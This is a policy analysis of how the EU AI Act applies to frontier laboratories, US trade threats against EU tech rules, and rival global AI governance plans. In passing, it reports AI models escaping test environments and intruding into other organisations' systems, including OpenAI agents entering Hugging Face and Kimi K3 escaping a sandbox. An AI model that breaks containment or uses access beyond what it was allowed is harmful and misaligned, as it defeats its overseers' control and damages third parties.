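It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, a problem that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised when it reported the investigation. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's definition of a GPAI model also excludes models at that stage. A laboratory could therefore argue that an unreleased model was not yet subject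 to the Act when it escaped.

The Commission could reply that the exemption doesn't apply if the model was already on sale in the EU. If the company released it there later, the duty to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a model should cover what went wrong during development. People familiar with the matter described a similar theory to Bloomberg, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The notification rule also slightly supports the Commission's case, because it can require a company to report a model that is still in training.

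The research exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but a model's intrusion into a real company's computers probably does not count as such testing. The Act defines it as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned these intrusions.

The laboratories have a strong argument if they never released the model, but a weak one if Europeans could buy it. If a court accepted the argument for all internal testing, the EU could regulate a model only after some of the most serious accidents had become possible. California's SB 53 leaves a smaller gap because it also requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The EU could close its gap by amending the Act again, but it has only just finished the last amendments.

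The exemption is unlikely to excuse the companies from answering the Commission's questions, because both have other models on the EU market and the Commission can ask how they manage those models' risks.

By early December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. It told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. It also wanted to know whether the intrusions had affected any organisations in the EU. Any such effect could make it easier to show a risk there. Stanciuc wrote that formal investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January. To open one, the Commission would have to rely on a particular reading of the research exemption, and American laboratories would then know how much of their pre-release work the EU means to supervise.

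## How American officials and competing companies see the EU AI Act

A formal European investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic would be the first real test of how the US government responds to enforcement of the AI Act. American officials have criticised European technology rules since the first weeks of Trump's second term and have repeatedly threatened tariffs over them. But almost all these threats concern other measures: the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest platforms treat their competitors; the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers illegal content on platforms; and national taxes on digital services.

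### Vance's speech in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also argued that when a "massive incumbent" requests safety rules, officials should ask whether those rules would help the public or the incumbent.

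He objected most sharply to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which he said "America cannot and will not accept". He cited the DSA and the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, and said that some small companies had blocked European users to avoid the GDPR's costs.

The AI Act was a poor example at the time, because its first prohibitions had applied for only nine days and its duties for AI models would not apply for another six months. But Vance's appeal to Europeans to support rules that foster AI instead of strangling it clearly covered the Act too, and his listeners took it that way. Associated Press (2025) called the speech a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks, and noted that more than 60 nations signed the summit's statement but the United States did not. American business groups and free-market think tanks welcomed the speech. R Street's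 *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* approved of its "full-throated rejection" of precautionary regulation, and Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, praised Vance for no longer treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

Later official criticism was just as broad. The National Security Strategy of December 2025 urged Europe to give up its "regulatory suffocation". At a G20 ministerial meeting around the start of September 2026, American officials called for AI to be deregulated, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *US pushes looser approach to AI regulation, while EU pushes new law* (2026).

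The US Mission to the EU made the most direct American objection to the AI Act's model rules. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that it had written to the European Commission to argue against adopting the draft Code of Practice in its existing form. The Commission published the final version of the code in July.

### What the trade threats were about

| Date | American step | European measure behind it |
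|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | White House memorandum preparing tariffs | Digital services taxes; the DMA and DSA |
| April 2025 | Letter to the Commission | Draft Code of Practice under the AI Act |
| August 2025 | Threat of tariffs and limits on chip exports | Digital taxes, "Digital Services Legislation" and "Digital Markets Regulations" |
| December 2025 | Threat of fees or restrictions on European service companies | Lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives affecting American service companies |
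| June 2026 | Threat of a 100% tariff on French wine | France's tax on digital services |
| July 2026 | Threat of an investigation and tariffs | A DMA fine for Google |
| August 2026 | Renewed trade pressure | Supply-chain laws on the environment and human rights |
| November 2026 | Proposed 15% tariff on EU goods | Excess manufacturing capacity |

Only the April 2025 letter was specifically about the AI Act, and Bloomberg reported no tariff threat in it. The threats of August and December 2025 were worded broadly enough to include the Act. The December threat named Mistral among the European companies that could face retaliation, but the American complaint was about how Europe treats American service companies in general.

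The usual legal instrument is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate a foreign government's policy and impose tariffs if the policy is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. In July 2026, American lawmakers asked Trump to use it against the DMA and DSA. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that they complained the two laws fall disproportionately on Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon. The Commission has consistently denied this.

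Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. It found that Google gave its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services better placement in search results, and stopped app developers from steering users to cheaper offers outside its app store. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and announced a trade investigation, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. In early November, Echikson and Bologa still described the investigation as one Trump had talked about launching.

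A Chinese trade specialist pointed out the force of such a threat in the business outlet Yicai (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*). Tariffs would probably hurt European exporters that have nothing to do with technology, which would give a winemaker or a carmaker a reason to ask Brussels to go easier on Google. Trump has also threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that plan new digital taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).

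The two latest disputes have little to do with AI. In August, the United States complained that the EU had not weakened its supply-chain laws enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026). In November, USTR (2026) ruled under Section 301 that 14 economies burden American commerce by producing more manufactured goods than markets can absorb. Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026) lists the EU, China, Japan and India among them. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) reports that the proposed tariff for the EU is 15 percent, with comments due by 5 January 2027. The EU and the United States had already agreed to that rate in their July 2025 trade deal, so USTR may simply want a new legal basis for it.

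### Why a fine under the AI Act would matter

American threats have tended to follow European fines. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business, Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation the same day. In December 2025, the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the DSA. Eleven days later, USTR threatened European service companies. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton from the United States. As a European commissioner, Breton had championed both the DSA and the AI Act, but the department's complaint was about the DSA. X's fine was about a twenty-fifth of Google's, so the American response doesn't seem to depend much on the amount.

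The Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking the AI Act's rules on AI models only in August 2026, and has not used it. The lack of American threats over those rules is therefore weak evidence that the US government accepts them. Trump could well respond to a fine for OpenAI as he did to the fines for Google.

The claim that EU rules discriminate against American companies would be harder to sustain for the AI Act than for the Digital Markets Act (DMA). By 2024 the Commission had designated seven companies as "gatekeepers" under the DMA, five of them American. By one count, 7 of the 12 developers that meet the threshold for the AI Act's strictest model rules are American. European regulators also fine Chinese companies. In 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million for sending Europeans' data to China.

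A case under the AI Act would also be about something different. A dispute over a company ranking its own hotel listings first is commercial, and an American president can present a fine for it as protectionism. If a laboratory's model had broken into a European organisation's computers, Trump would have to defend the laboratory over a security failure, after asking the same companies to hire outside auditors. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details, including how many incidents there were and where they affected the EU. If the Commission opens formal proceedings in December or January, the 15 percent tariff will still be only a proposal, and European exporters will be nervous.

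### The argument that the Act helps China

Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, connects these complaints with the race argument. Nagrath wrote the article for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models and high-risk systems.
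2. American companies supply most of both in Europe.
3. They will therefore pay most of the compliance costs and risk the largest fines.
4. This leaves them with less to invest in research.
5. Chinese companies sell little in Europe, so they avoid the cost and can catch up.

Nagrath has good evidence for the second step. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, 7 are American and 1 is European. American chatbots receive more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese ones receive 0.03 percent. More than 76 percent of German companies that use AI rely on American models, while 2 percent rely on DeepSeek and 1 percent on Alibaba's Qwen. For high-risk uses, Nagrath cites Palantir's police software in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, and an industry report in which 65 percent of the main companies in European health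 AI are American.

The traffic figures come from Statcounter, which counts the visits that chatbots send to websites, so they would not include a company's use of a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers. The German survey should pick up some of that use, but it also found little.

These figures show who is exposed to the Act but not that it slows research, and Nagrath doesn't estimate the cost of compliance. If a large developer needed 200 specialists at $500,000 a year each, which is surely a generous estimate, it would spend $100 million a year. That is about 0.3 percent of the roughly $32 billion that Microsoft spent on research and development in its 2025 financial year, and would hardly affect a lead of several months. The burden would be heavier for a young laboratory, though few can afford to train a model above the threshold.

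There is also a limit to what the Act can take from an American company. Let $R$ be its yearly profit from Europe before the cost of compliance, and $K$ that cost. Selling in Europe still adds

$$R - K$$

to what it can spend on research. If $K$ were larger than $R$, the company could leave. A Chinese competitor that sells nothing in Europe has neither the cost nor the profit, so it is not better off than an American company that stays. The Act reduces an American advantage in Europe but, fines aside, can't turn it into a disadvantage.

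Nagrath's case is stronger on fines. The Act caps them at a percentage of worldwide turnover, including revenue unrelated to AI. Nagrath cites the 7 percent cap, which applies only to prohibited practices. But even under the lower cap for model providers, Microsoft could be fined up to $8.5 billion, about 65 percent of the $13 billion a year it expected from AI.

This is a real objection to the way the EU sets fines, but it applies to any company with large businesses outside AI. Alibaba, which makes most of its money from online shopping and cloud computing, had revenue of about $137 billion in the year to March 2025. A fine of 3 percent of that revenue would cost it about $4.1 billion, which must be many times what it earns from AI in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic sell almost nothing except AI, so their maximum fine is close to 3 percent of their AI revenue.

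Nagrath accepts that the Act covers any provider in the world whose models reach users in the EU. Chinese companies avoid the costs of compliance only while they stay out of the EU market. If Alibaba or Moonshot began to win European customers from OpenAI, it would take on the same duties as OpenAI.

The threshold offers a better argument for ITIF's conclusion. Chinese developers have fewer chips, so they are more likely to build a capable model that stays below the threshold, as DeepSeek did with V3. The Act would then presume systemic risk in a comparable American model above it but not in the Chinese one, unless the Commission designated the Chinese model. Fairness between American and Chinese developers will therefore depend a good deal on how often the Commission uses that power.

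### What the companies did with the Code of Practice

On 1 August 2025, the Commission published its first list of signatories to the Code of Practice, which had about two dozen companies. Amazon, Microsoft and three other leading American developers signed in full, but their public positions varied.

| Company | Decision in 2025 | Stated view |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed in full | The Code advances transparency, safety and accountability |
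| OpenAI | Signed in full | Signing fits its plans to expand in Europe |
| Google | Signed in full | The rules could slow European AI and expose trade secrets |
| Mistral | Signed in full | Also asked the EU to pause the rules for two years |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | The copyright rules are "clearly over-reach" |
| Meta | Refused | The Code creates legal uncertainty and goes beyond the Act |

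Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected to "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" and predicted that they would throttle frontier models in Europe and hold back the European companies that build on them. Meta also had a practical reason to be wary, because its main models at the time were open-weight, which gave it less control over their use than OpenAI had over ChatGPT's.

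xAI's choice is more revealing. The company accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk, which is the part that comes closest to limiting frontier development. It rejected the chapters on copyright and transparency. A company that signs the copyright chapter promises not to get around paywalls when it collects training data, to respect websites' instructions to automated visitors, and to take steps against output that infringes copyright. Google's complaints included copyright too. American developers were defending lawsuits over their training data at the time, so they had good reason to avoid new promises on the subject. But this is a dispute about who pays for books and articles, and it would exist if China had no AI industry.

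Vance's suspicion of incumbents that ask for regulation is reasonable in general, because a large company can afford a compliance department and a small competitor may not be able to. Anthropic already had a written safety policy when it signed the Code, so the safety chapter would have required less new work from it than from a competitor starting from nothing. But Meta, one of the largest incumbents, refused to sign, and xAI, founded in 2023, accepted the safety chapter. The Code's safety duties also apply only to the most powerful models, so nearly all small developers are exempt.

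Objections from European companies support the claim that the rules are burdensome but weaken the claim that they are aimed at Americans. Mistral joined Airbus, ASML and others in asking for a pause in July 2025, and signed the Code within weeks. Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, said he had not joined their appeal because it did not go far enough. Siemens mostly puts AI into industrial products, so it has little reason to worry about a duty to test for loss of control. Its complaints concern the rules for uses of AI, which the EU has since relaxed or postponed, and their overlap with other European laws.

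### Chinese developers in Europe

No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot still have to comply with the Act if they offer models in the EU, but DeepSeek's early conduct under European privacy law gives reason to doubt that it will. In January 2025 the company told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as unlawful, after the company had not stopped sending German users' data to China.

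American companies can fairly complain that the Act is easier to enforce against them than against Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices, customers and large revenues in Europe, so they have much to lose by ignoring the Commission. A developer that publishes its weights from Beijing and earns little in Europe has less to lose, and a fine against it may be hard to collect. The Commission's first known questions about safety went to the two American laboratories. Those questions were justified because the laboratories' models had broken into other organisations' systems, but to apply the Act even-handedly, the Commission would need to ask Chinese developers similar questions. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, escaped from a test environment in August 2026.

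Uneven enforcement would give Washington good reason to demand that the EU question Chinese developers too, but not that it stop questioning American ones, since stopping would leave Europeans with less protection from both.

### The Act as a warning

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often cite Europe as proof that regulation holds back the industry. Bolt (2026) made this argument in *Europe Has No Frontier AI Industry — but Plenty of New AI Rules*, an article for the conservative site Townhall that also blamed strict data-centre rules. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz used an older version of the argument, crediting light regulation of the early internet for America's lead over Europe.

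The AI Act can't have caused most of the gap between American and European AI. Its rules for AI models took effect only in August 2025, when the United States already led by a wide margin. Nagrath cites an annual report that counted 40 American foundation models and 3 European ones for 2024. Mistral started in Paris in 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. More plausible causes are Europe's smaller supply of venture capital, its expensive electricity and a market divided by language and national law, though investors may also have held back because they expected the rules.

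Europe's experience is a useful warning about broad rules for AI uses, but little guide to rules for a few frontier developers. Colorado adopted a law in 2024 that, like the EU's, singles out "high-risk" systems and divides duties between developers and users. In August 2025, after complaints from businesses, its legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026. In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione first proposed a similar bill, but the version that became law in 2025 dropped most of the duties for private companies. The EU itself postponed its high-risk rules in 2026. Legislators in all three places found it hard to write one set of duties for every important use of AI.

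### The Act as a bargaining object

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came closest to offering a deal. In Brussels on 24 November 2025, he suggested that the United States could settle the dispute over steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU found a more "balanced" approach to its digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this blackmail.

Lutnick spoke five days after the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. If Washington was bargaining for relief from the AI Act's model rules, it got none. The Commission began enforcing them on schedule on 2 August 2026, nine days after Trump's threat over Google. The American government has not publicly named any change to the model rules that would lower a tariff. Trump and his officials seem to care much more about the DMA, the DSA and digital taxes, which already cost American companies money. The AI Act would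 become more useful to bargain over if the Commission began fining American laboratories.

Trading tariff relief for weaker safety duties would not help coordination. The United States and the EU could instead reduce duplicate work. The six American companies in the White House Accord are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and the Code already calls for signatories to use independent evaluators. If the Commission accepted a good American audit as evidence under the Act, the companies would save money and Washington could claim a concession. The EU would not have to change its law, but it would need to see that the audits were thorough, and the American standards for them do not exist yet.

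### The Act as a precedent

Supporters of AI regulation in the United States rarely call for copying the whole Act. State laws on frontier models resemble the European rules most closely. Like the Code, California's SB 53, signed two months after the Commission published the Code, relies on a written framework for catastrophic risk and on incident reports. OpenAI had asked Governor Gavin Newsom to let companies satisfy state requirements by signing the Code, which would have given a European document legal weight in California.

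But the resemblance doesn't prove that California copied the EU, because both governments drew on safety policies that the laboratories had written for themselves, beginning with Anthropic's in September 2023. American policy has also influenced the EU. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations about six weeks before EU negotiators agreed on their own threshold of $10^{25}$. SB 53 uses the American figure.

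Some researchers at American universities have worked directly on the European rules. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code's transparency chapter. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, joined two members of the European Parliament and several civil society groups in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, asking EU leaders to enforce the rules fully. They want the Commission to be ready to go beyond requesting information and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the Act's strictest duties depend largely on what companies declare about themselves, a weakness American legislators should notice, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

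The new Congress may be more sympathetic. Echikson and Bologa think the Democrats' positions on AI safety could bring American policy much closer to Europe's, and Smith also expects closer ties. So far, these predictions are based mostly on what candidates said about AI. Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee have defended European governments' right to regulate illegal content, but that applies to laws like the DSA rather than the AI Act. A member who wants mandatory testing also has little to gain from praising a foreign law that Trump's supporters regard as an attack on American companies.

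Congress could still learn from the Act without mentioning it. SB 53 gives California no power to test a model, while the AI Office can demand access to one and appoint experts to evaluate it. Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI Safety Board would need powers and staff similar to the AI Office's. Anyone designing such a board would benefit from seeing how OpenAI and Anthropic respond to the Commission, and whether 40 safety specialists are enough to judge their answers.

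## Competing European, Chinese and American plans for global AI rules

The European Commission wants a global pact on AI. China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. The United States rejects global rules but leads Pax Silica, an alliance to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI depends on.

| | European pact | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
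| Members | None yet; the EU is working through the G7, the G20 and the UN | 29 founders, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan |
| Content | Shared rules on AI; no published text | Cooperation on AI and its governance | Secure supply chains; "pro-innovation" policy |
| Legal force | None | A treaty that creates an organisation | Political declarations |
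| Status in early December 2026 | Renewed push since the American midterms | Signed on 16 July | Ten members signed a wider declaration on 15 November |

The United States is not in WAICO and China is not in Pax Silica, so neither group could set a limit that covers nearly all frontier developers. The G20 and the UN include both countries, but neither forum can bind a great power against its will.

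### The refusal in Paris

The disagreement was already public in February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris. About 60 states, including China, signed a declaration in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a copy of a Financial Times report, called their refusal a setback for French President Emmanuel Macron, who had hoped to build an international consensus.

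The two governments refused for different reasons. British officials found the text too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. Vice President JD Vance objected to "overly precautionary" regulation, but said the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI.

The declaration was not binding, so the burden of complying can't explain either refusal to sign it. But if the United States had signed, other governments could have quoted the declaration against American policy.

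### Europe's case for a pact

In November 2026, the EU tried again to win Trump over after earlier efforts had failed. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU hoped that a weakened president and voters' anger at technology companies would make agreement easier. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw a chance to discuss global governance with the new Congress, but expected this to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, argued that incidents such as the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents often cross borders and will probably happen again. The EU also warned that fierce competition leads companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing.

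These are good reasons for a pact, but the midterms do little to make one possible. The president negotiates treaties, and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them. A Democratic Congress could more easily pass domestic rules that resemble Europe's, though Trump could veto them.

Each of the EU's three forums also has a drawback. The G7 produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, but China is not a member, and the United States is due to chair the group in 2027. The G20 includes both countries but works by consensus, so either can block a text. The UN General Assembly can outvote both countries, but its resolutions on AI aren't binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a binding AI convention, which the Biden administration signed in September 2024. The convention exempts national security, and China took no part in negotiating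 it.

American sceptics can fairly object that the EU would give up little under a pact because it has few frontier developers. But Europeans also bear risks from models that they don't build and can't inspect before release. That gives European governments an honest reason to want common rules, even if the rules would also protect European companies from a competitive disadvantage.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

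On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in Shanghai and China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan's 13 points are mostly about development, including digital infrastructure, data, energy and help for poorer countries. In the point on safety, China proposes risk assessment, a system for testing AI, and shared information about threats. The plan also supports the UN as the main forum, and proposes no limit on how capable a model may be.

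A year later, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". At the World AI Conference the next day, Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

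*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty, which makes WAICO the most formal of the three plans. But a treaty can require governments to support an organisation without requiring any company to test a model. Xinhua's account mentions neither inspections nor any duty for developers. WAICO could matter a good deal to countries that buy Chinese AI if it later writes technical standards, but it would restrain frontier development only if Beijing accepted a limit on its own companies.

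China mainly objects to groups that exclude it. After ten Pax Silica members signed their declaration in November, China's foreign ministry said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed "small circles", as Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) reported. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and make the members' own companies lose markets.

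The economic argument is partly right, since a country that avoids the cheapest supplier pays more. But governments may accept the higher price as insurance, and China gave them a reason to do so when it announced export controls on rare earths in October 2025. The complaint about exclusion would also be stronger if WAICO were recruiting more widely. The EU had received no formal invitation to join by 23 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026).

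Countries do not have to choose one side. Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also lists it as a member of Pax Silica.

### American opposition to global rules

Trump stated the American position most bluntly on 19 November 2026, when he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it. He also said that super intelligence was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold America back in its race with China.

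Trump administration officials also object to global AI rules because of who would write them. The White House's AI Action Plan criticized international bodies for promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and said Chinese companies had influenced some of their standards on facial recognition and surveillance. In the UN General Assembly, more than 190 countries have one vote each, and most have no frontier AI developer. A majority could therefore support rules whose costs would fall mainly on American companies.

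That objection is reasonable against majority voting but weaker against a treaty, which binds only the countries that join it. Technical standards are a more realistic worry, because companies may have to follow them to sell abroad even if their own government voted against them.

The United States is more willing to cooperate in groups whose members it chooses. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that no existing group was "purpose-built to manage the AI economy". According to Brussels Report (2026), he wanted an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement that he associates with "digital sovereignty". He thinks that idea leads countries to duplicate each other's investments. Pax Silica would promote "innovation sovereignty" instead.

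The Pax Silica alliance began in December 2025. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members promise to reduce "excessive dependencies", protect sensitive technology and build trusted data networks. The declaration calls trustworthy AI systems essential to security but sets no safety standard for them.

The United States signed the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Under the declaration, members should jointly protect sensitive technology whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage, as well as critical infrastructure such as ports, power networks and communications. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists five planned working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks"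 and one on "SI security and resilience".

Pax Silica's practical results are uncertain. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a fund for the alliance, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount is small compared with the cost of one advanced chip factory, which can exceed $10 billion. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports criticism that the alliance is unfocused, centred on the United States, and odd in its membership because it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

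Some of its projects are also unpopular. More than 70 organisations in the Philippines have joined a network against a planned industrial hub near Manila. The hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day and displace hundreds of Indigenous people, according to Maxwell (2026) in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*.

American officials will also sign declarations with China, but so far not on AI. On the day of Trump's speech, he, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed on a text covering UN reform, oil products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) contains no clause on AI. The Lima sentence on human control of nuclear weapons would have fitted easily into the nuclear paragraph, and including it would have added Russia to the commitment, after Russia had opposed similar wording before. Its absence is a missed opportunity, though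 nobody has said publicly whether one of the three refused it or nobody proposed it.

### Europe inside an American alliance

The EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led chip alliance, on 25 June 2026, while enforcing the kind of law that the alliance's founder wants less of. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives the reasons as more secure chip supplies and new opportunities for European business. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour, while France and several others had questions about the alliance's effect on European regulation, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* reports that France saw the alliance as an attempt to colonise Europe. Chinese commentary took up this criticism. In Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost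 of AI independence* (2026), Ding Chun of Fudan University warned that Europe might have to buy more American technology and accept American restrictions on chips.

The Commission tried to protect itself in a statement to the member states. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join* reports that, under the statement, the declaration is not legally binding, the EU keeps its "regulatory autonomy", and the Commission would seek confirmation that Europe can buy advanced chips without export restrictions. So membership does not oblige the EU to weaken the AI Act, but it gives Washington another forum in which to ask for that.

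The November declaration revived the dispute. Some member states thought that "sensitive technology" and "critical infrastructure" were defined so broadly that Washington could use the terms to press allies into new restrictions. The Biden administration had already issued a chip rule in January 2025 that gave 10 EU members nearly unrestricted access and put limits on the other 17. Trump withdrew it before companies had to comply, but it showed that American controls could divide the EU's single market.

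The Commission wanted the text to explain that the EU reads "super intelligence" as "artificial intelligence", the term in its own law. Guancha reports that the final version has a footnote saying this for some participants. The member states did not authorise the Commission to negotiate until 11 November, and it could not get permission to sign four days later. American officials expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign within the week.

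### British, Canadian and UN proposals

Three smaller efforts are meant to avoid a choice between these plans. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so Britain too is reluctant to act first. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board, and a group of European campaigners and researchers has asked EU leaders to support it. The UN created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. The panel can summarise evidence but not prescribe policy, and it does not cover military AI, but the United States still voted against appointing its members.

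Canada's proposal may be the most promising for Washington and Beijing, if its name reflects its design. The name echoes that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired. That board cannot compel anyone, but both the United States and China belong to it, and both have adopted its standard that the largest banks must be able to absorb heavy losses. Each country had its own reason to want safer banks, and regulators already had the power to inspect them, whereas American regulators have no such power over frontier AI models.

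### How European rules can spread without a pact

The EU can influence AI elsewhere without anyone's agreement. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules abroad. The effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules everywhere because that is easier than running two versions of a product, and de jure when other governments copy the rules into their own laws.

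The de facto effect depends on a simple comparison. Let $c$ be the cost of applying a European rule to customers elsewhere and $s$ the cost of keeping a separate version for Europe. A company applies the rule everywhere when

$$c < s.$$

For an AI developer, the answer differs from one duty to the next.

| Duty in the AI Act or Code of Practice | Can a company confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Test a model for dangerous abilities | Hardly; the results apply to the same model everywhere |
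| Protect a model's weights from theft | No; thieves need only one copy |
| Respect copyright in training data | Only by training a separate model |
| Mark synthetic content | Often, by checking the user's location |
| Restrict or withdraw a model | Yes |

Europe can therefore spread knowledge about a model more easily than it can limit the model's release elsewhere. If tests for the AI Office revealed a serious danger, a company could keep the model out of Europe and still sell it in America. However, its staff, its insurers and American officials might then know about the danger.

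During its 2023 dispute with Italy, OpenAI made some changes to ChatGPT worldwide and others only in Europe. Italy's data protection authority had forced ChatGPT offline there for about a month. Shortly before the service returned, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their chats out of training. It introduced an age check only in Italy, and a form for objecting to the use of personal data only in Europe.

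Other companies have kept products out of the EU. Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 denied companies based in the EU the right to use the versions that handle images. Meta had blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation, and it did not change the models for everyone else. Privacy law seems to have been the main obstacle, but a developer could respond to the AI Act in the same way.

There is some evidence that the Code of Practice has changed safety policies. xAI missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a final framework on managing AI risks, then published one that August, less than three weeks after the Commission listed it as a signatory of the safety chapter. The timing suggests that the Code helped. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had such frameworks before the Code existed, so it explains less of what they did. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in 2022 that the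 rules for high-risk uses would have a de facto effect, but this can't be tested until the rules apply in December 2027.

### What other governments have copied

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is the best evidence for the de jure effect. Like the European law, it sets extra duties for "high-impact" uses and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. But it is much milder. It has no list of prohibited practices, and its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), with a grace period of at least a year. Its safety duties for the largest models start at $10^{26}$ operations, which is the American threshold rather than the European one.

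California is weaker evidence because SB 53 and the Code both draw on the laboratories' earlier policies. Developers can meet SB 53's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that California has approved, but the law has no such provision for European rules.

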